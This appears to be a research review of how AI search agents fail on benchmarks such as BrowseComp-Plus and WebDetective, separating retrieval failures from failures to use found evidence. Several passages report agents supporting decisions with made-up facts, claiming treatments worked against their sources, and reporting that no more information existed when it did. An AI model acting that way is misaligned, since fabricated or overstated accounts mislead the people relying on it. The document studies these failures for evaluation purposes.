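The oracle condition removes distractors as well as the need to search. In it, GPT-4.1 reads about 42,000 tokens of evidence, compared with at most 22,000 tokens of results from its nine or so searches. But the evidence is all relevant, and most of the search results aren't. If GPT-4.1 had found all six documents along with forty wrong ones, it might have scored well below 93.5%. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests agents on choosing studies for a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of existing research), and its design can separate the effect of finding the right documents from the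 effect of removing distractors. In one condition, the right articles come first in the results and ordinary results fill the remaining places. In the other, the model gets only the right articles. Any difference between the two is the effect of distractors.

The oracle comparison also doesn't separate the retriever's failures from the agent's. Chen and colleagues take GPT-4.1's result as a sign of how much a perfect retriever could achieve, while in the first version of the paper they explain Qwen3-32B's result by its weakness at reasoning while using a search tool. Both explanations are plausible, but they attribute the same kind of gap to different components. Even a perfect retriever can only answer the queries it gets, so an agent that never searches for the assistant professor won't see the staff page. A model that searches once and gets five results also can't collect six documents.

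Several experiments correct one part of the search process and leave the rest unchanged. In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) let small agents write their own queries, but moved any retrieved document containing the right answer to the top of the list. If no retrieved document contained it, they left the list as it was. On seven sets of mostly easier questions, the average score (word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1) rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 0.440 to 0.558 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers call retrieval a key bottleneck, but better ranking alone left most of the gap to a perfect score. Some of that gap comes from strict scoring of the wording, and the method does not move up documents that supply only an intermediate step.

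*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* changes the queries instead. Its 1,608 questions concern invented future events, so models can't answer from memory, and another model simulates the search engine. Qwen3-32B answered 91.0% correctly when given all the facts and 18.4% when it had to search. Adding instructions on how to write queries that this engine would answer raised its search score to 27.2%, closing only 9 points of the 73-point gap. MindWatcher, another 32-billion-parameter model, scored lower with the facts supplied (85.0%) but answered 38.6% correctly when it had to search, about twice Qwen3-32B's score without the added instructions.

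That engine gives useful results only for queries about a single fact and returns noise for anything broader, while a real search engine might return a page covering three facts. The 73-point gap may therefore be wider than it would be on the web, though Qwen3-32B had a gap of the same size on BrowseComp-Plus.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. It tests a system that answers questions from a retailer's databases and documents. In separate tests, the researchers told the system which data sources to consult, or gave it the plan of steps, the answers to intermediate steps, or all the evidence. With all the evidence, the system got 97% to 99% right. Telling it where to look helped, but in most cases the plan or the intermediate answers helped more. An ordinary oracle test,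 which supplies all the evidence at once, would have shown only the 97% to 99%, and a reader might have spent money on a better retriever when the system also needed help with planning.

### Less headroom than before

The 58-point gap comes from a model from early 2025. *CORE* tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained for search, on the original BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 4.6% without tools, 62.6% with basic retrieval and about 80% with the full system, which refines its searches and manages what stays in the context window. The model knew hardly any of the answers beforehand, so memory can't explain why the full system beat GPT-5, which scored 70.1%.

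*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 with BM25, the older kind of retriever, and separate tools for searching, browsing the results and reading documents. The project's page, *Deep Research · Lexical Retrieval · Search Agents*, reports an accuracy of 83.1%, 27 points above GPT-5's score with BM25. It attributes the gain to careful configuration of BM25 and deeper result lists as well as the stronger model. GPT-5.5's score is still about 10 points below GPT-4.1's in the oracle condition, where the model is given the right documents, although GPT-5.5 would probably beat GPT-4.1 there too.

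GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents on average, but that figure doesn't show whether its remaining errors came from searching or reading. If the agent missed about a third of the evidence for each of the 17% of questions it got wrong, and none for the others, average recall would still be close to 95%. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking which documents the agent found for each wrong answer and how it used them.

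## Where searches go wrong, step by step

BrowseComp-Plus lists the documents that contain each answer, so researchers can check an agent's trajectory against that list. In a study published in August 2026, Liu and colleagues did this for six agents that had each attempted all 830 questions.

### Six agents, one search tool

All six agents run on models that anyone can download. Three are mid-sized (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch), and three are much larger (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1). The agents all used the same harness and the same retriever, which was the embedding model that raised GPT-5's score to 70.1%.

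| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Median searches per question | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

The most accurate agent made the fewest searches and the least accurate made the most.

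The researchers classified each wrong answer as a retrieval gap if the trajectory contained no gold document, or as a utilization gap if it contained at least one. This step needs no judgement from a person or a model, although GPT-4o judged whether the answers were right. The researchers counted runs that ended without an answer as wrong and classified them the same way.

### Dividing up the errors

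Kimi K2.6 got 69.2% of the questions right and 30.8% wrong. It failed on about 14.8% of all questions without ever retrieving a gold document (48% of the errors), and on about 16.0% despite retrieving at least one (52% of the errors).

More than half of those errors are runs in which Kimi never gave an answer. Liu and colleagues also report the split for finished runs alone, and the rest follows by subtraction:

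| Kimi K2.6, per 100 questions | No gold document found | Gold document found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 3.5 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Gave no answer | 11.3 | 5.2 | 16.5 |
| All errors | 14.8 | 16.0 | 30.8 |

Kimi had usually found the right document when it gave a wrong answer, but usually hadn't when it never answered. Counting only the finished answers would make Kimi look good at searching and bad at reading, because it would leave out the 11 questions in 100 on which Kimi searched without success until it hit a limit.

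For the other five agents, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors came from not finding the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro is within a point of Kimi on accuracy, but most of its errors are of this kind, so the two would need different fixes. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer on 38% of questions, nearly always because its context window overflowed. Liu and colleagues' percentages imply that about six in ten of these runs had not found a gold document, although they say that the runs often had.

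In 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the agent found no evidence documents, so it never reached the right subject. In the rest, it found pages that supported some of the clues but missed the page with the answer. Kimi had found every gold document in 71.4% of its utilization gaps, and gpt-oss-120b had done so in 56.8%.

"Found" is a generous word here. A gold document counts as found once it appears among the search results, where the agent sees only its first 512 tokens. That opening usually includes the answer, but for 13.5% of the questions no gold document shows it that early. Some utilization gaps may therefore be cases in which the agent never saw the relevant passage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, measured how much opening the page matters, using gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus. The agent answered correctly 61.8% of the time when a gold document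 appeared in its results and 86.7% of the time when it opened one. (Agents open pages that already look promising, so opening the page doesn't explain the whole difference.)

Liu and colleagues also ran an oracle test in which they gave GPT-4o the evidence documents for each question and no tools. It answered 87.5% correctly. With only the gold documents it scored 87.4%, so the additional evidence pages made almost no difference. The six agents averaged 59.5% when they searched for themselves. The 28-point difference reflects both the supplied evidence and a change of reader, since GPT-4o replaced each agent's own model. The researchers treat 87.5% as roughly the most that these agents could reach, which is probably too low, since GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% in the equivalent test.

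The researchers also found that 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers closely resemble the right one as strings of characters, and they think tidier formatting would recover these points with little effort. But the method compares characters, not meaning. By that measure "1986" is 75% similar to "1987", which puts a wrong year in the band they label as formatting errors. GPT-4o had also already marked these answers wrong.

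### Accuracy follows what the agent finds

Across the six agents, accuracy correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with the share of evidence documents found within the first 25 searches. It correlates less with the share of opened pages that turned out to be evidence (0.50) and only weakly with the amount of text in the final context (0.16). Agents that ran more search rounds tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.77).

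The comparison covers only six agents, and GLM 5.1 may simply be better than gpt-oss-120b at everything, including searching. Liu and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, those that found one did far better (73.8% against 2.2%). The researchers then fitted a regression to 4,919 trajectories, controlling for question difficulty. An agent whose recall of gold documents was one standard deviation higher was about 30 percentage points more likely to be right. No feature of how the agents searched had nearly as large an effect. Differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b, and the rest may come from better use of the same pages, for example.

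These agents could rarely answer without a gold document, so accuracy naturally depended on finding one. But agents that searched more did not tend to find more. On questions that some agents got right and others got wrong, the agents that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average.

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on the open web, using 200 BrowseComp questions and a commercial search service. Nobody has labeled the relevant pages on the open web, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer the question. GLM 5.1 scored 64.0% with about 65 tool calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.5% with 81. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5-35B 30.5%. The correlation between accuracy and having enough facts was again 0.99, while the correlation between accuracy and the number of calls was 0.12.

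This is only a partial replication. It covers the four agents that finished within the budget, and it relies on a model to decide whether the facts suffice, which is close to grading the answer. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of the errors, a larger share than before, but the four agents exclude Kimi, the only one whose earlier errors were mostly of the other kind.

Researchers who label errors in individual steps tend to find the problems after the search stage. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) classifies only 2.9% of search steps as errors and attributes many failures to how agents commit to, check and combine what they have found. This is compatible with the retrieval gaps that Liu and colleagues report, because a sensible query that returns nothing useful isn't a mistake, even if many such queries leave the agent without an answer. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test built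 on Korean web pages, also places many failures after the agent has found the evidence.

### Early evidence and long tails

To see when agents find evidence, Liu and colleagues divided each trajectory into steps, each consisting of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of steps turned up no new evidence documents. Between 50% and 70% of all steps returned no evidence at all, and another 20% to 29% returned only evidence the agent already had.

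These percentages make the searches look worse than they are. A question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, so even an agent that found all of them, one at a time, would add no evidence document in about 24 of 30 steps. A search can also be useful without adding a document from the list, for instance by ruling out a candidate or turning up a name to search for next.

After five steps, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document on 51.9% of the questions and Tongyi DeepResearch on 28.8%. After 25 steps, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share. Liu and colleagues summarize this as evidence arriving early or never, which is a little too strong. They estimate that stopping every run after 20 steps would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, so about one correct answer in ten depends on evidence found later. The real loss could be larger, because the estimate assumes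 that an agent forced to stop would still give the same answer.

In failed runs, which ended in a wrong answer or none, the model kept searching long after it last found new evidence. These runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but their last new evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 steps later on average. The stretch after the last new evidence was three to six times as long as in successful runs.

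That stretch fills the context window. The researchers sorted the text in each agent's final context by where it came from:

| Source of the text | Share of the context |
|---|---|
| Previews of search results | 66% to 85% |
| Pages the agent opened | 2% to 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3% to 25% |

Each search adds up to five 512-token previews, or about 2,560 tokens, so thirty searches can add nearly 77,000. Previews made up 85% of Tongyi DeepResearch's context, the highest share of any model, which explains why its window overflowed even though it opened fewer than four pages per question. Opening fewer pages would free very little space compared with trimming or clearing old results.

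### Why failing searches run long

Failed runs would be long even if every search were equally likely to find the answer, so their length alone doesn't show that long searches cause failure or that agents would do better if they stopped sooner. Take an invented agent that has a 5% chance of finding the answer on each search, stops when it finds it, and gives up after 40 searches. It succeeds on 87% of questions. Its successful runs average 14 searches, while every failed run has 40. That is nearly three times as many, about the same ratio as in the real data. If the agent had to give up after 20 searches, its success rate would fall to 64%.

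An agent keeps searching because it hasn't found the answer, and Liu and colleagues interpret their data this way. In between 48% and 64% of failed runs, the agent never found a gold document, so it was reasonable to keep searching.

Unlike the invented agent, real agents become less likely to succeed as the search goes on. One likely reason is that searches on easy questions end sooner, so those still running are mostly on hard ones. Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b attempt about 6,000 questions 16 times each, searching a collection of 15 million documents. It solved about 30% of the questions on nearly every attempt and more than a fifth on almost none. Failed attempts used 71.7 tool calls on average, against 38.4 for successful ones, and most of the extra calls were searches. The number of searches within an opened page hardly differed (3.2 against 2.8).

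Experiments that change how much an agent searches give better evidence of cause and effect, and in these experiments more searching helps. When Li and colleagues raised the turn limit for BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose until it levelled off at around 100 turns. Chen and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b with the embedding model at different effort settings. At low effort it made 1.9 searches per question and got 13.4% right, and at high effort it made 23.9 searches and got 34.6% right. High effort also means more reasoning between searches, so the gain can't be attributed to searching alone. An agent that stops after two searches also has a different problem from one that is still rewording the same query after fifty.

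Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, looked for the point at which further searching stops helping. They tested seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus and two other document collections, one of them legal. At each step on BrowseComp-Plus, they branched off a copy of the run and asked it to answer immediately or say that it had no candidate answer yet. In one example, an agent took 23 steps to answer, although the answer had been available from the eighth. Most agents reached nearly their final accuracy within several steps, but GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually. As runs went on, the searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen.

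The researchers then added a controller, a second model that monitors the run and either lets it continue, stops it and asks for an answer, or steps in with a critique and a substantially different query. It decides using signals such as how many of the latest results are new and how many of the question's clues the agent has covered. On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller cut searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch gained the most, with accuracy rising from 37.9% to 47.9% on fewer than half as many searches. The other six agents gained about 2 points on average. One agent searched more with the controller because it had tended to stop too early.

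This is better evidence than a comparison of long and short runs, because the same agent attempts the same questions with and without the controller. But the controller does more than decide when to stop. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than several of the agents it supervises, and on BrowseComp-Plus it also gets a human-written list of the question's criteria. Recall rose for all seven agents, so at least part of the benefit came from better queries.

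### A bird from the wrong country

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for a bird. The clues describe a state with the fifth-tallest capitol building, 2.1% population growth, a governor who married in a particular year, and a border with a region of a neighboring country. The state is Idaho, which borders British Columbia, and the answer is the mountain bluebird.

Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and their capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues until only Idaho fitted. GLM 5.1 took the clue about the border to mean that the state might be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found a way to make each remaining clue fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Both agents used the same retriever and made almost the same number of searches, 37 for Kimi and 38 for GLM. GLM went wrong by misreading the question, which led it to search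 for information about the wrong country.

The same habit of settling early on one candidate can help. Another question depends on identifying the author of a 2020 article. GLM added and dropped conditions in its queries until it had isolated the author, and it finished in 19 rounds. Kimi guessed at later parts of the puzzle, such as which video game was involved, tried 54 new directions, and used up 90 searches without finding the author. Over the whole test, GLM correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM got wrong.

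Liu and colleagues also measured how much each query differed from the one before. They call the change a pivot if the two queries share less than a quarter of their words and a repeat if they share at least 85%. Kimi pivoted on 70% of its moves and GLM on 47.5%, but across the six agents pivoting had no clear relation to accuracy. Gpt-oss-120b repeated itself most often, on 5.0% of its moves, and no other agent went above 1.5%. The researchers take repetition as the clearest behavioral sign of a failing agent. That is plausible, but the link between repetition and finding gold documents loses statistical significance once the regression controls for the agent, so it may reflect little more than the fact that gpt-oss-120b both repeats itself and does badly.

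### The queries or the retriever?

Liu and colleagues argue that the retrieval gaps must come from the agents' queries. All six agents used the same retriever, yet the average share of gold documents found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%.

The first half of the argument is right, because a shared retriever can't explain why one agent finds more than another. But the retriever could still be the reason all six fall short, and a better one might help every agent more than better searching would. Queries don't explain all the differences between agents either. The harness rejected 11.3% of Tongyi DeepResearch's searches because they were in the wrong format, and many of its runs stopped when the context window overflowed.

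Measuring how much the retriever contributes to search failures requires changing it while keeping the agents the same. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentIR* with three agents on BrowseComp-Plus. They built a retriever that reads the agent's latest reasoning as well as its query. In one run, the agent's query was "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary embedding model treated it as a search about video game studios. The agent's reasoning just before the query showed that it was looking for a Grammy-winning musician who had made a dance track in the back room of a small studio.

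| Retriever | Tongyi DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| Embedding model used by Liu and colleagues | 50.7% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| AgentIR, which also reads the reasoning | 66.3% | 67.0% | 64.7% |

The three agents score within about three points of each other when they use the same one of these retrievers. Switching from BM25 to AgentIR raises each agent's score by more than 30 points, and all three make fewer searches. In the same table, gpt-oss-120b scores 49.5% with the retriever it used to score 38.0% in the six-agent study, so some of the spread between agents may depend on their settings.

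The researchers tested the two parts of the gain separately with Tongyi DeepResearch, starting from the smaller embedding model they had built on, which reached 48.7% accuracy. Giving that model the agent's reasoning without further training raised accuracy to 55.5%. Training it on agents' searches instead, while showing it only the query, raised accuracy to 59.4%. The improvement from training comes from the retriever, because the retriever got no extra information about what the agent wanted. The improvement from adding the reasoning could reflect either a better retriever or a poorly written query, since the agent knew what it was looking for and a better query-writer would have included it.

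Other studies do find problems with the queries. In *QREF* (2026), 26.8% of runs (11 of 41) ended in a correct answer when every batch of queries was useful, compared with 6.2% (16 of 259) when at least one batch was useless. Longer runs have more chances to include a useless batch, though, so this gap partly reflects the length of failed runs. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the agent Miro-30B searches persistently but is held back by ineffective queries and by missing the useful parts of its results.

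The strongest evidence against blaming the queries alone comes from a harder kind of search. In *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 184 researchers reviewed 207 of their own recent computer science projects and marked which earlier papers had advanced the work or could have done. An agent gets the research question as it stood at the start of the project and has to find those papers among about 191,000. The best single retriever put 48% of them in its top 20, while the best agent put 42% there, although it could use a retriever as many times as its limits allowed.

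About half of the target papers never appeared in the results of any search the agents made. The first search, which used the question as written, found about two-thirds of the target papers that agents saw, and later searches added few. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 reword 100 of the questions. Adding a more specific continuation raised the share of target papers found from 40% to 44% for broad questions but lowered it from 42% to 37% for narrower ones. Searching with imaginary abstracts cut the share by about half. They infer that the retriever doesn't place these papers near the questions they helped to answer. Papers that the researchers looked at and rejected were at least as similar to the questions as the ones they credited.

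But GPT-4.1 reworded the questions without seeing any results, whereas an agent can use the results of one search to improve the next. In one traced run, the second search ranked a target paper first, while the original question had ranked it below 100th. In another, three of the four target papers were in the top 30 for the original question, but the agent never saw them because each search showed it only ten papers and its follow-up queries turned to general work on transfer learning. Knowing better what to look for also helped. When the researchers gave an agent the title and abstract of the finished paper, the share of target papers it found for broad questions rose from 39% to 50% with the same retriever.

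Evidence in *ScholarCatalyst* is also more a matter of judgement than evidence in BrowseComp, because it is harder to say whether a paper inspired a project than whether a page gives a governor's wedding date. In a small check on one project, coauthors picked out only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author had credited with inspiring it.

A retrieval gap is a mismatch between the words of a query and what the retriever does with them. *AgentIR* narrowed it with a better retriever, and the controller experiment did so with another model's queries, so these experiments don't support blaming only the query or only the retriever. It makes sense for a team that can't change its search engine to start with the agent's queries, but that doesn't show that the search engine was good enough.

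### Agents that don't look

Some agents fail because they don't realise that they need to search. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 tasks in which the first page points towards the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is on another page. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent checks the customer's order history. The tasks cover shop administration, Reddit moderation and suspicious Wikipedia edits. The researchers ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks, with at most 25 steps per task.

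They separately scored the share of necessary pages the agent visited, the quality of its reasoning, and its decision. On the Wikipedia tasks, the agents visited around 30% of the necessary pages. Most of that was the starting page, which loads automatically, so the agents hardly investigated at all.

The researchers then added hints that pointed the agent towards the evidence.

| Task | Change in necessary pages visited | Change in correct decisions |
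|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit moderation | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Wikipedia edits | +3.2 points | 0 |

On the first two kinds of task, the agents could reach the evidence and use it, but often didn't search for it unless prompted. The gains from hints may be slightly overstated, since the researchers used the better of two kinds of hint for each result. The researchers explain the Wikipedia result as a failure of judgement, in which agents fail to overrule a plausible article even when they find evidence against it. That may be so, but the hints barely increased the number of pages visited on that task, so most agents still hadn't seen the evidence against the article.

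The decisions were also often better than the reasoning behind them. Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions on the Reddit tasks and 30.3% for its reasoning. There are only a few possible decisions, and near misses get 80% of the credit, so an agent can score well without finding much. In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, the agent supported its decision with made-up facts, such as figures that weren't on any page it had visited.

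## Models that find the evidence and still answer wrongly

In most of the studies so far, models read evidence easily but struggle to find it. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when it had the right documents, and for five of Liu and colleagues' six agents, most errors came from never finding a gold document. In other studies, models often have the facts they need and still give a wrong answer.

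*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examines 20 logs of agents answering health questions and finds failures in combining the evidence in 18 of them. Some agents reported that a treatment worked although they had retrieved a review that called the evidence insufficient. Others reported precise risk reductions that appear in none of their sources. *IterSynth* (2026) describes an agent that relies on a running summary of its findings. The summary sometimes included two facts but not the relationship between them. When sources conflicted, a wrong claim could enter the summary early, and the agent then tended to search for support for it.

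### Questions that give away the route

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires linking facts from several pages. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, argue that ordinary multi-hop questions make the job too easy, because their wording contains the route. They illustrate this with three ways of asking for Graham Cornes, the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes:

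- "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" spells out every step.
- A question in the style of BrowseComp asks for a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The route isn't there, but the clues fit only one man.
- "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" has neither the steps nor the clues. Song and colleagues call this a hint-free question.

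One page about Kane would normally answer the last question. To prevent this, the researchers built WebDetective, a test that they released in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The agent works in a closed copy of Wikipedia, where each name along the route stays masked until the agent opens the page before it. Kane's page leads to his brother Chad, Chad's to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's to her husband Graham. The test records every page the agent visits.

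To make the questions, the researchers took simple Wikipedia questions, removed the direct link between subject and answer, and searched for the shortest remaining route through the links. They kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed again when any one piece was missing. Two people then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200. Just over half need two steps, and most of the rest need three.

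The Cornes example also has a weakness. Half-brothers can have different fathers, so a cautious model could follow the whole chain and reasonably decline to answer.

### Separate scores for finding, using and refusing

Besides the final answer, WebDetective scores whether a model had "sufficient knowledge" for a question, meaning every link in the chain, either from a page it opened or from memory. To test memory, the researchers ask the model to fill in any link it missed, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". A model that takes a different route also counts as having sufficient knowledge if a judge model can answer the question from the pages visited. The search score adds credit for right answers that combine a short search with remembered facts.

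The knowledge utilization score is an F1 score. Its recall is the share of questions with sufficient knowledge that the model answered correctly, and its precision is the share of all attempted answers that were both correct and backed by sufficient knowledge. The good refusal score, also an F1, is high if a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, and only then. Song and colleagues combine the two:

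generation score = (good refusal F1 + knowledge utilization F1) / 2 × share of questions with sufficient knowledge

The researchers tested 25 models, each with up to 40 tool calls and a context of 32,000 tokens. The best, o3-Pro, passed 56.0% of the questions. GPT-5 scored 80.0% for search but 23.2% for generation, and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode scored 72.0% for search and 11.2% for generation. The researchers conclude that models struggle more with combining evidence than with finding it.

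The generation score exaggerates the contrast, though. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions. If it had answered all of those correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest, its generation score would have been only 35%, because it would never have refused.

Counts of questions are easier to interpret. With only 200 questions, the published percentages pin down the underlying numbers:

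| Model | Passed | Had sufficient knowledge | Right with it | Right without it | Refused (justifiably) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 142 | 83 | 29 of 58 | 6 (3) |
| o3 | 53.5% | 140 | 83 | 24 of 60 | 1 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 158 | 88 | 13 of 42 | 3 (2) |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 148 | 84 | 17 of 52 | 49 (19) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 148 | 75 | 14 of 52 | 39 (13) |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 145 | 41 | 2 of 55 | 6 (2) |

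GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions correctly when it had sufficient knowledge, far below the scores in the oracle tests. It had sufficient knowledge for 70 of the 99 questions it didn't get right. Qwen3-235B had sufficient knowledge nearly as often as Grok-4 but got half as many of those questions right.

The table also shows that the OpenAI models rarely refuse. o3 lacked the knowledge for 60 questions and declined to answer one. Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far more often, but usually on questions for which they had sufficient knowledge. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best good refusal score, 54%, but passed only 13.5% of the questions.

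Guessing raised the scores of the stronger models. o3-Pro correctly answered half of the questions for which it lacked the knowledge, perhaps because the researchers had checked only that Qwen3-235B couldn't answer them from memory. A pass rate doesn't penalize wrong answers more than refusals, so guessing can't lower a model's score, but someone relying on the answer might well prefer a refusal.

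### Forgotten facts and cluttered runs

Song and colleagues also tested why models failed despite having sufficient knowledge. They asked each model the question again, giving it only the relevant evidence it had found. If the model now answered correctly after failing in its original run, they say it was "led astray" by everything else in its context. If it still couldn't answer, although it had correctly filled in each missing link when asked separately, they call this "forgetting".

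Averaged over all the models, forgetting was about 10 points more common than being led astray, and the researchers conclude that resisting distraction is the smaller problem. But gpt-oss-120b, which had a 100% forgetting rate, accounts for over a third of that gap. The five models with the highest pass rates also differed from the weaker ones. Four were led astray more often than they forgot, and o3 did both equally often. GPT-5 was led astray on 52 of its 158 questions and forgot on 28.

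Irrelevant text may not be the only reason a model answers wrongly. Supplying only the relevant evidence removes that text, but it also reveals the route to the answer, as the six documents about Kelly and Becky did.

The longer 2025 version of *Demystifying Deep Search* describes runs in which agents found that Chad was Kane's brother but didn't open Chad's page, and repeatedly reported that no more information existed even when told to continue. In other runs, agents reached Chad's page but then searched for Kane again, filling a small context window with text they had already read.

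### EvidenceLoop

The researchers also built an agent, EvidenceLoop, to tackle these failures. Three solvers explore in parallel for up to three rounds. After each round, one agent extracts the useful findings and another merges them into a short summary for the next round. EvidenceLoop stores every page in memory with an ID number, so a summary line such as "Kane has brother Chad" comes with a pointer to the full text.

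When a solver proposes an answer, it must break the answer into separate claims and attach a source ID to each. A verifier opens the sources and checks that they support the claims and that the claims together answer the question. If either check fails, the solver gets feedback and continues.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, EvidenceLoop raised the pass rate from 20.0% to 25.0%, a gain of ten questions. Knowledge utilization rose from 15.6% to 23.8%, while the share of questions for which the model had sufficient knowledge stayed at 61.5%, so the gain came from better use of the knowledge it had. The good refusal score did not improve. The pass rate also rose from 20.5% to 28.5% with a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 19.0% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air.

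With the later DeepSeek-R1, most of the improvement in knowledge utilization remained after removing either the memory or the verifier, though Song and colleagues credit those two parts. Utilization was 16.4% for the plain agent, 25.0% for the full system, 24.4% without the memory and 23.5% without the verifier. Some of the improvement probably came from allowing up to nine attempts at each question instead of one.

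### Losing track of what to look for

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine the same problem on older sets of multi-hop questions. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question of who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. Although the collection contained the right passages, the paper's agent searched for the newspaper, settled on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for it, and spent the rest of its searches on Nell's marriage.

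To tell whether a search failed because of a poor query or a weak retriever, Wei and colleagues keep the retriever fixed and change only how the agent decides what to search for. If the changed agent then finds a passage, the retriever was able to return it. This separates the two causes better than comparing different agents does, but if the agent still doesn't find the passage, either cause remains possible.

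ExecutionRAG is a checklist that the model keeps as it searches. After one initial search, the model writes down the sub-questions it must answer, then searches for one open sub-question at a time and records the passages that settle it. Software outside the model prevents open sub-questions from silently disappearing from the list. The model should answer only when no sub-questions are open, but it decides for itself when each one is settled.

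They ran GPT-4o-mini with and without the checklist on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a set that needs two to four linked facts, and gave each wrong answer one cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Two grading methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
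| Total | 551 | 533 |

The checklist removed 148 cases of missing evidence but only 18 errors. Accuracy rose more in a separate run behind the main results, from 44.9% to 50.2%. With a different retriever, missing evidence fell from 383 cases to 274, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Wei and colleagues infer that once agents find more of the evidence, the main difficulty becomes judging whether it is enough.

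That may be right, but some of the shift comes from the labels. When the agent with the checklist ticks off an item too early and answers with a passage missing, the researchers count a reasoning error, but they count the same mistake as missing evidence when the agent has no checklist. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the rise in reasoning errors. An agent that gives up with a passage missing is also left out of the first row of the table. The true fall in missing evidence is therefore smaller than 148, though we can't tell by how much from the published counts.

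The checklist helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of linked questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, where most questions need only two facts, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

### Reading the evidence afresh

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, change little about the search but change how the agent answers. Their agent sees the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and opens up to six, keeping notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs. The same model then answers in a new call from the question and the exact text of the opened paragraphs, without the notes, the earlier reasoning or the agent's own proposed answer.

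One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister Mary. Reflexion, a competing method that retries with written feedback on its failures, read these facts in all five attempts and named the mother each time. In a run of the new method, the agent also proposed a wrong answer, but the final model call, given the same paragraphs, correctly answered Mary.

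On three sets of questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, the method scored 8 to 33 points higher than an ordinary agent on word overlap with the right answer. It made about 5 model calls per question, compared with 12 for Reflexion.

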